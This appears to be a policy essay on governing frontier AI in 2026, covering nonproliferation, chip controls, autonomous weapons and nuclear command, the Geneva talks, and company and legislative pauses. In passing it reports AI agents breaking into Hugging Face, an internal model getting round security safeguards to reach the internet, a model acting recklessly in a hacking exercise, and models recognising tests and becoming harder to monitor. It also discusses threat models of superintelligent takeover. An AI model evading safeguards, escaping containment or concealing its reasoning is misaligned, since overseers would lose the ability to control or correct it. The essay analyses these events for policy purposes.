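The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a general strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that a government or rich company can easily afford to train one. Better methods and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost. They also argue that a licensing system would restrain only people who comply with it, and that governments would need increasingly harsh surveillance to enforce it as training became cheaper.

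They also think successful restrictions would create new dangers. Fewer developers would mean less competition and more power for those that remained. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines that ran Windows. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared when somebody leaked a powerful model's weights.

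Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, so that it can withstand misuse and recover from it. They would put much of the protection at the point of attack. Email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find flaws before criminals do. Such defences work even if the attacker uses a stolen model, an open-weight model or one that nobody knew existed.

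The June order supports their worry about power, though here the government held the power. Officials disabled a product for customers around the world without consulting the departments that normally review export licences. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Published rules with a fixed compute threshold would avoid some of these problems.

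Their claim that restrictions are unworkable is less convincing, because a temporary restriction can still be useful. Miotti agrees that better algorithms and smaller hardware could soon make monitoring impossible, and concludes that governments should act before then. Resilience also takes time to build. When Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first, it used a temporary restriction to make software more resilient. Fist and colleagues likewise recommend both investing in resilience and extending the American lead over China.

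The deeper disagreement is about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control. A society can learn and recover from a wave of fraud or even a serious cyberattack, but not from extinction, and defences such as better email filters would not stop a superintelligent system from taking power. Someone who gives that outcome even a small probability has reason to want some limits on who can build such systems, as well as stronger defences against the weaker ones that will spread anyway.

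### Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement with China

Supporters of chip controls say the controls would help bring about a pause. They argue that China has little reason to accept one if it expects to win the race, but would find a mutual halt more attractive if it were short of chips and falling behind. On this view, the United States should give up its advantage only as part of a deal, as it would with weapons. Fist and colleagues list greater leverage in international negotiations as one benefit of a longer American lead.

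Critics reply that Washington has enough leverage but too little of Beijing's trust. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration introduced its controls to negotiate a pause, so Beijing has good reason to see them as an attempt to hold China back. Chips have so many civilian uses that denying them looks more like an oil embargo than a ban on selling fighter jets. China has leverage too. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. It also promised unspecified countermeasures against the remote-access rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That rule took effect on the day Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

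The H200 episode weakens the argument that chip controls give Washington leverage, because an offer to sell chips gives it less leverage if China's government would rather keep them in a warehouse than let its companies depend on them. Controls on chipmaking machines probably give Washington more to bargain with, since China wants to make its own chips and finds the machines much harder to replace. But the more China builds a separate supply chain, the less an eventual agreement could rely on counting the output of a few Western-aligned manufacturers.

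Lifting the chip controls now, with nothing in return, would give up whatever leverage they provide in seeking an agreement with China. It might not restore much trust either, since a later president could reimpose them. Keeping the controls without saying what would end them also wastes that leverage. They would help most if the United States named its terms, such as a verified limit on training that bound both countries, and offered to relax the controls as China complied. China might not believe the offer, however, because American policy on a single chip reversed direction twice within a year.

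## Limits on AI in weapons and in nuclear command

Chip and model controls restrict who can have powerful AI. Governments could also restrict what they let AI do, starting with the use of force. Armed forces could accept such limits without anyone having to stop training frontier models.

### How weapons could turn a failure into a catastrophe

People have recovered from AI failures so far partly because they had time to notice them. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, which would have been far too slow if the agents had controlled weapons.

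Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with unmanned boats that automatically return fire. A faulty sensor makes one boat shoot, the other side's boats respond, and dozens are fighting before either admiral hears about it. After the first error, every boat works as designed. Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the main share index down by about 9% within minutes. An automatic five-second halt at a futures exchange helped stop the fall, but rival navies have no equivalent institution that can pause a battle.

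False warnings are the main danger in nuclear command. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the warning was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

A simple calculation shows why his judgment mattered. If false alarms come once every ten years on average and real attacks once every thousand, about 99% of alarms are false. A system that launched at every alarm would start a nuclear war after about ten years on average. An officer who rejected 99 of every 100 false alarms would extend that to about a thousand years. AI might reduce the number of false alarms, but engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks to train it on, and officers might stop questioning a system that was nearly always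 right.

Armed forces could also give an AI system direct control of weapons. A misaligned system that already controlled an army's drones would not need to hack weapons or persuade people to fight for it. Obedient drones would likewise let a would-be dictator use force without having to persuade people to fight.

The evidence for these dangers is thin. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. He wants researchers to develop these scenarios before a catastrophe forces them to.

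Limits on weapons would also not prevent several other ways AI could cause extinction. They would not stop a terrorist from using AI to design a pathogen. A superintelligent system could hack remotely piloted weapons or build its own, and no treaty between governments would restrain it. People could lose control gradually by handing over companies and public offices to AI until they could no longer take them back. Even a nuclear war might not kill everyone, though the famine afterwards could kill billions.

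### Autonomous weapons and human control

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Remote pilots choose the targets of many military drones, so those drones are not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, such as the guns that ships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

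Human control can mean that an operator must approve each attack (a human "in the loop") or that an operator watches the weapon and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). It can also mean only that people set limits in advance, such as the type of target, the area and how long the weapon stays active.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the operator cannot judge the machine's recommendation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after the system had classified them as enemy missiles, although people were in charge both times. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people.

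Many campaigners ask for "meaningful" human control, meaning that the operator understands the weapon, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and has time to intervene. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the armed forces much more discretion.

The usual proposal for a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control and those that target people directly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Regulations on the other weapons could, for example, limit where and for how long they operate and require that someone can switch them off.

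This proposal would ban drones that search for human shapes and weapons that keep changing their own targeting rules after deployment. It could still allow a ship's missile defence, or a drone that hunts tanks for half an hour in an area without civilians.

The ban on unpredictable weapons matters most for existential risk. Anthropic did not foresee how far Mythos 5 would go in a hacking exercise, so a general commanding a swarm run by a similar model could hardly claim to predict its behaviour. According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the ICRC said that clear international rules are more urgent because AI systems could act beyond the control of their developers and users.

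A ban on weapons that target people would make it harder to assemble the arsenal a dictator would need. But neither ban would cover AI that only recommends targets to a person, or AI that analyses nuclear warnings.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees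 text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution calling for negotiations. It received 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote showed broad support for negotiations, but the weapons convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

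The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In early October, the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted binding rules within one year.

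Russia delayed the conference on its first day by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats then spent the week weakening the text to satisfy the objectors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates binding rules.

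| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal force undecided |
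| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Because decisions required consensus, the other countries had to keep making concessions or leave with nothing, whereas majority voting would have let them go ahead without Russia.

The final decision gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, A News reports. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The rules support Løvold's harsher judgment, since Russia or the United States can veto a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

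Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, without the objectors. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most of the world's countries joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect many civilians, but it would do much less to reduce existential risk, which depends heavily on the countries with the strongest AI and the largest nuclear arsenals.

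### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* cites it as a precedent for cooperation between rivals.

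The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to launch. It doesn't stop either country from using AI to interpret satellite data or recommend a response, so a president could still order a launch because of an AI system's mistake. It also leaves out Russia. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but Russia had made no comparable promise when Biden and Xi met. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

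The second understanding is broader and much vaguer. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. "SI", or super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

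A promise to involve a person in every military decision would rule out most autonomous weapons, but a promise that covers only "major" actions would allow a general to approve an offensive in which thousands of drones pick their own targets. Bessent did not define "major", and VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Trump and Xi also met President Putin that day, and the three jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to *Trump,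 Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026).

Officials can still cite an unwritten understanding when they object to a risky project or ask the other side for details. But neither country could show that the other had broken this one, because nobody has published what it requires. The two governments could use their new AI dialogue to define "major" in writing and to list the decisions that no machine may take.

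### National policy and company limits

American policy regulates autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on these weapons requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. In September 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

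China says it supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity. China also defines fully autonomous weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 paper, it counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could learn to exceed what people expected of it. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would change little.

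AI companies can set limits of their own, but several have loosened them. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Claude models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not want to use Claude for either, but that a supplier should not decide how the military used its tools. Amodei refused. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence, but he thought current frontier models were too unreliable to run them.

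On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant to keep it out of defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

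OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as Trump's order. The agreement allowed any lawful use but barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said that later changes in policy would not loosen this clause. Even so, the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

The dispute shows that one company can achieve little alone, since the government found another supplier within hours. Limits set by companies would be stronger if every leading developer adopted the same ones, or if Congress made them law, but they still wouldn't bind an army that used an open-weight model.

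### Objections and replies

Opponents of a new treaty say existing law is enough. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Some governments add that machines could follow these rules better than frightened or angry soldiers. That may become true for some tasks, and a total ban would then lead to more civilian deaths.

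The laws of war are meant to limit suffering, not to prevent escalation. An autonomous vessel that sank a submarine carrying nuclear missiles could obey every rule that protects civilians and still cause a nuclear war. Existing law also works largely by punishing people afterwards, which is difficult when no person chose the target and useless after a global catastrophe.

Another objection is that nobody can verify compliance. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other within minutes. Inspectors could examine the records of an attack, but the owner could falsify them. This is a serious weakness in any rule about how a weapon makes decisions.

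Rules about where weapons go are easier to check. Under a 1972 agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised not to manoeuvre dangerously near each other or simulate attacks on each other's ships. Governments could agree to keep armed unmanned boats a certain distance from each other's warships, and radar would show whether they complied. Such a rule would reduce the risk of the accidental battle described above, even if nobody could inspect the software.

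The hardest objection to limits on AI in weapons is that a country that accepted them while its enemy did not might lose territory or soldiers. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone gets through when a piloted one fails. Missile defences often have to react faster than any person can.

The two-part proposal addresses some of this because it would still allow missile defences and many attacks on vehicles. It would not help a commander who wants autonomous drones to hunt enemy infantry. During a war, few governments would give up such drones unless the other side did too, and a mutual promise is hard to trust without verification.

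Countries give up much less by limiting AI in nuclear command than by limiting it in other weapons. The United States, Russia and China all keep some missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot easily find, so a first strike would be unlikely to destroy their ability to retaliate. Their leaders can therefore wait until they know whether a warning is real. Automatic launch would save a few minutes but make a fatal error much more likely.

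### Which weapons bans have held

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent because governments adopted it before the weapons had spread. Members of the weapons convention agreed in October 1995 on a protocol that forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. At the time, the United States was developing such lasers and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Pentagon cancelled its main programme the same month, and no army is known to have regularly used such weapons since. The protocol has no inspectors, so a weapons ban does not always need verification.

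Several conditions made the ban on blinding lasers easy to keep. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy and could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The forbidden purpose was narrow and clear, and the idea of thousands of blinded veterans horrified the public.

Anti-personnel mines are a less encouraging comparison. They are cheap and useful to a country that expects an invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the 1997 treaty banning them because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

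Battlefield drones that choose their own targets look more like mines than like blinding lasers, because they are cheap and effective and a threatened country will want them. There may still be some time to act. Activists say that armies have used such drones only in select cases, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). But a ban will be harder to agree on once armies have built their tactics around these drones.

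Automatic nuclear launch is closer to the blinding laser because it offers little military benefit, the forbidden act is easy to define, and most nuclear powers have their own reasons to avoid it. A written promise by all nine nuclear-armed states not to automate launch would therefore be a more realistic first goal than a general ban on autonomous weapons, and it would guard against a much larger catastrophe. To cover false warnings as well, the promise would have to require people to check any alarm against evidence that the same AI system had not processed.

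## Pauses and speed limits set by companies or by one country

Limits on weapons leave developers free to train ever more capable models. A pause would stop that training for a while, and a speed limit would slow it down. A company can adopt either measure on its own, and a government can require either of every company in the country, without waiting for a treaty. But developers elsewhere can carry on, which limits how much time these measures can gain.

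### What a pause has to settle

If a company stops training, it doesn't produce a more capable model. If it stops internal use, the model exists but doesn't write the company's code or help design its successor. If it stops only the release, staff can use the model for anything before customers get access.

The Observer opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for slowing only releases. Developers would keep developing more capable models but test each one thoroughly before selling it, as drug companies do. Unlike a drug, though, an AI agent can get out of the laboratory by itself. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so delaying their release would not have stopped them.

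Somebody also has to decide what triggers the pause. An accident is a clear trigger, but the pause then comes after the harm. A test result can trigger it earlier, but tests can miss the danger, as Anthropic's audits missed the recklessness of Mythos 5.

A company can pause the same day it sees a problem, but it decides for itself when it has done enough to resume. A law takes longer to pass and gives that decision to officials. Either kind of pause can end on a fixed date or when models meet a safety standard. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive before the safety work is finished. A safety standard fits the purpose of the pause better, but if no developer can meet it, the pause continues indefinitely.

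### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

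In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two, because current models go wrong in revealing ways.

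OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Transformer reported at the time that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change therefore removed the promise in a close race, where it would have mattered most.

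In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but did not call for an immediate stop.

The companies' own pauses in 2026 were short, and most covered only part of their work.

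| When | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
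| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date announced |
| From November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better |

OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it had lifted at least part of the pause by then.

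These episodes show that companies can stop quickly after an alarming incident, but none lasted nearly as long as the year or two that Amodei thinks would be valuable.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei sets out what he wants from Congress and what Anthropic is doing without waiting for it. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

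Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

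Six weeks is a significant amount of time in frontier AI development. Amodei points out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of work now produces about as much improvement as twelve weeks did then.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait.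 He hopes this will prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human involvement.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably short. If people lose control after six more generations of models, he calculates, the waits will have bought 6 × 14 = 84 days. Even that is too generous, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait:

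delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. In METR's pilot study, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, s was about 1.8. At that speedup, a 14-day wait delays research by only about 6 days, and a 90-day wait by about 40. If a new model made research ten times faster, the delays would be about 13 and 81 days.

The formula also shows the best feature of Amodei's rule, which is that it slows research only slightly while each model is only somewhat better than the last, but much more if self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 90-day waits would add about eight months in the first case and sixteen in the second, which would be a meaningful delay. The present 14-day rule is more like practice for a longer wait.

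Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm either measure. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as research that makes models more capable. Its account has some support, because it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing confirms that Anthropic moved a date, but it doesn't show whether the company used the time well.

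### What Amodei would put into law

Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do.

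The law would also stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability levels until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. A capability threshold should stay effective longer as training methods improve, but regulators can enforce it only if tests reliably show what a model can do. He proposes no specific thresholds and would leave an agency to set them.

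Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these rules but doubts that they would constrain companies much. Leading companies already test their models and pay outsiders to do so, and a company that wanted to mislead an auditor could write a risk report that looked fine. He also complains that the evaluators now inside the companies get less access than they were promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Amodei's plan depends heavily on these evaluators, who cannot check whether a company observed a waiting period if they cannot see which model did which piece of research.

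### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

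Altman and Brockman, who head a company that set out to build superintelligence, argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people no longer understood it. Their argument implies that solving alignment would not by itself make it safe to continue development.

They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next)

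Suppose a model gives the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. A better model would give these words higher probabilities and have a lower perplexity. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. OpenAI now publishes its models' perplexity over time, although competitors could learn from it.

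A low perplexity does not show how far a model exceeds human ability. Even small language models predict the next word better than people do, yet they are far worse at most jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Regulators would therefore need the "other evaluations" that Altman and Brockman mention, but models have started to recognise those tests, which are also becoming too easy for them.

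The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start because Astra's chain of thought has become a poorer guide to its behaviour. But the essay does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

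### Four options for an American law

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, spent about a week writing *How to pace the US frontier* after the July statement. The paper offers four options, which it describes as tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could order companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. That would leave no compute for training and little for auditors to dispute. Companies could still prepare by generating training data before the halt began, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees this as a stopgap until something better is ready.

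A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Imagine a company with a million chips and the following split before the rule:

| Use of the chips | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety research | 50,000 | 250,000 |
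| Making models more capable | 450,000 | 50,000 |

A training run that occupied 450,000 chips for one month would now take nine months. In practice the slowdown would be smaller. The AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety research would also make models more capable, with the same effect as another 50,000 chips, and this alone cuts the slowdown to 4.5-fold. Researchers with fewer chips would also choose their experiments more carefully, which would reduce the slowdown further. The company could sell more inference than before, so it would lose less revenue than if the chips sat idle.

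The effect would fade as the company bought more chips. If its total doubled every year, the 5% share would grow back to 450,000 chips in a little over three years. The government would have to keep raising the minimums, so the group wants it to measure frontier capabilities regularly.

Companies would look for loopholes. For example, a company could let an outside firm generate training data with its model, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from other research, so they would check that the company had published the code and results. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would then be paying for research that benefits its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid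 publishing them, which would make the results less useful.

A rule could also let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This resembles Amodei's waiting period but lasts much longer. In December 2026 it would have kept Fable 5.2 out of Anthropic's research, though probably not the early version of Mythos that the company was holding back in February. Like the shorter wait, it would slow research most if self-improvement became very fast. People who doubt this will happen could accept the rule because they would expect it to slow research only slightly. A fixed compute share, by contrast, gains most of its extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less able to help with safety.

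The group would prefer a limit on risk itself, if the government could carry it out well. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set level. The company would then have a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design, or to withdraw a model that tried to sabotage its successor.

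The example limit is a 1% risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a risk of about 40% in 17 months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project knows its figure is high, but in its example a race at full speed carries a 75% risk. Both numbers are illustrations. The assessors' estimates would be judgments too, and companies would press the assessors for low ones. An official who disliked a company could also use a subjective estimate to punish it. The order against Fable 5 in June makes this a serious reason to prefer rules about chips or dates, which auditors can check and apply equally to everyone.

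### A permanent ban and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Greg Casar, his partner in the House, described the bill's target as "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would be permanent, so developers could not avoid it by showing better safeguards.

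A permanent ban avoids the question of when to resume, but it still needs a limit that a company can recognise before crossing it. Officials would be too late if they waited for proof that a finished model was beyond human control. They would have to forbid training runs above some measurable level, and would face the same problems with compute limits and capability tests as other proposals do. Even if the newly elected Congress passes the bill, President Trump can veto it.

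The White House has taken a much weaker approach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to pause or slow down. Amodei notes that it encourages steps like the embedded evaluators he wants. The accord could also make a later law easier to apply by getting companies used to outside inspection.

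### Whether rivals simply move ahead

A company that stops while others continue delays the frontier only until a rival overtakes it. If it had a three-month lead and stopped for good, it would delay the frontier by about three months, plus any time its rivals lost because they could no longer copy it. If it had no lead, stopping would cause almost no direct delay.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google claims that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

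Google's releases show that it did not slow down, even though it agreed with pacing. They are weaker evidence that it gained from Anthropic's delay, because a model released in mid-November must have started training well before then, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Any loss to Anthropic will appear in 2027, when its next model arrives later than planned. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed nearly 16% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

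Some critics think Anthropic should stop anyway. Häggström supports a position known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it. By the arithmetic above, the direct benefit of stopping alone is small, so the case for SURA depends on raising awareness. If a leading company gave up tens of billions of dollars in revenue because it thought its own product too dangerous, legislators might take more notice than they have of essays. But they might also conclude that the problem had gone away, or turn to a less careful supplier. No company has tried this, and one that did would struggle to reverse the decision if it failed.

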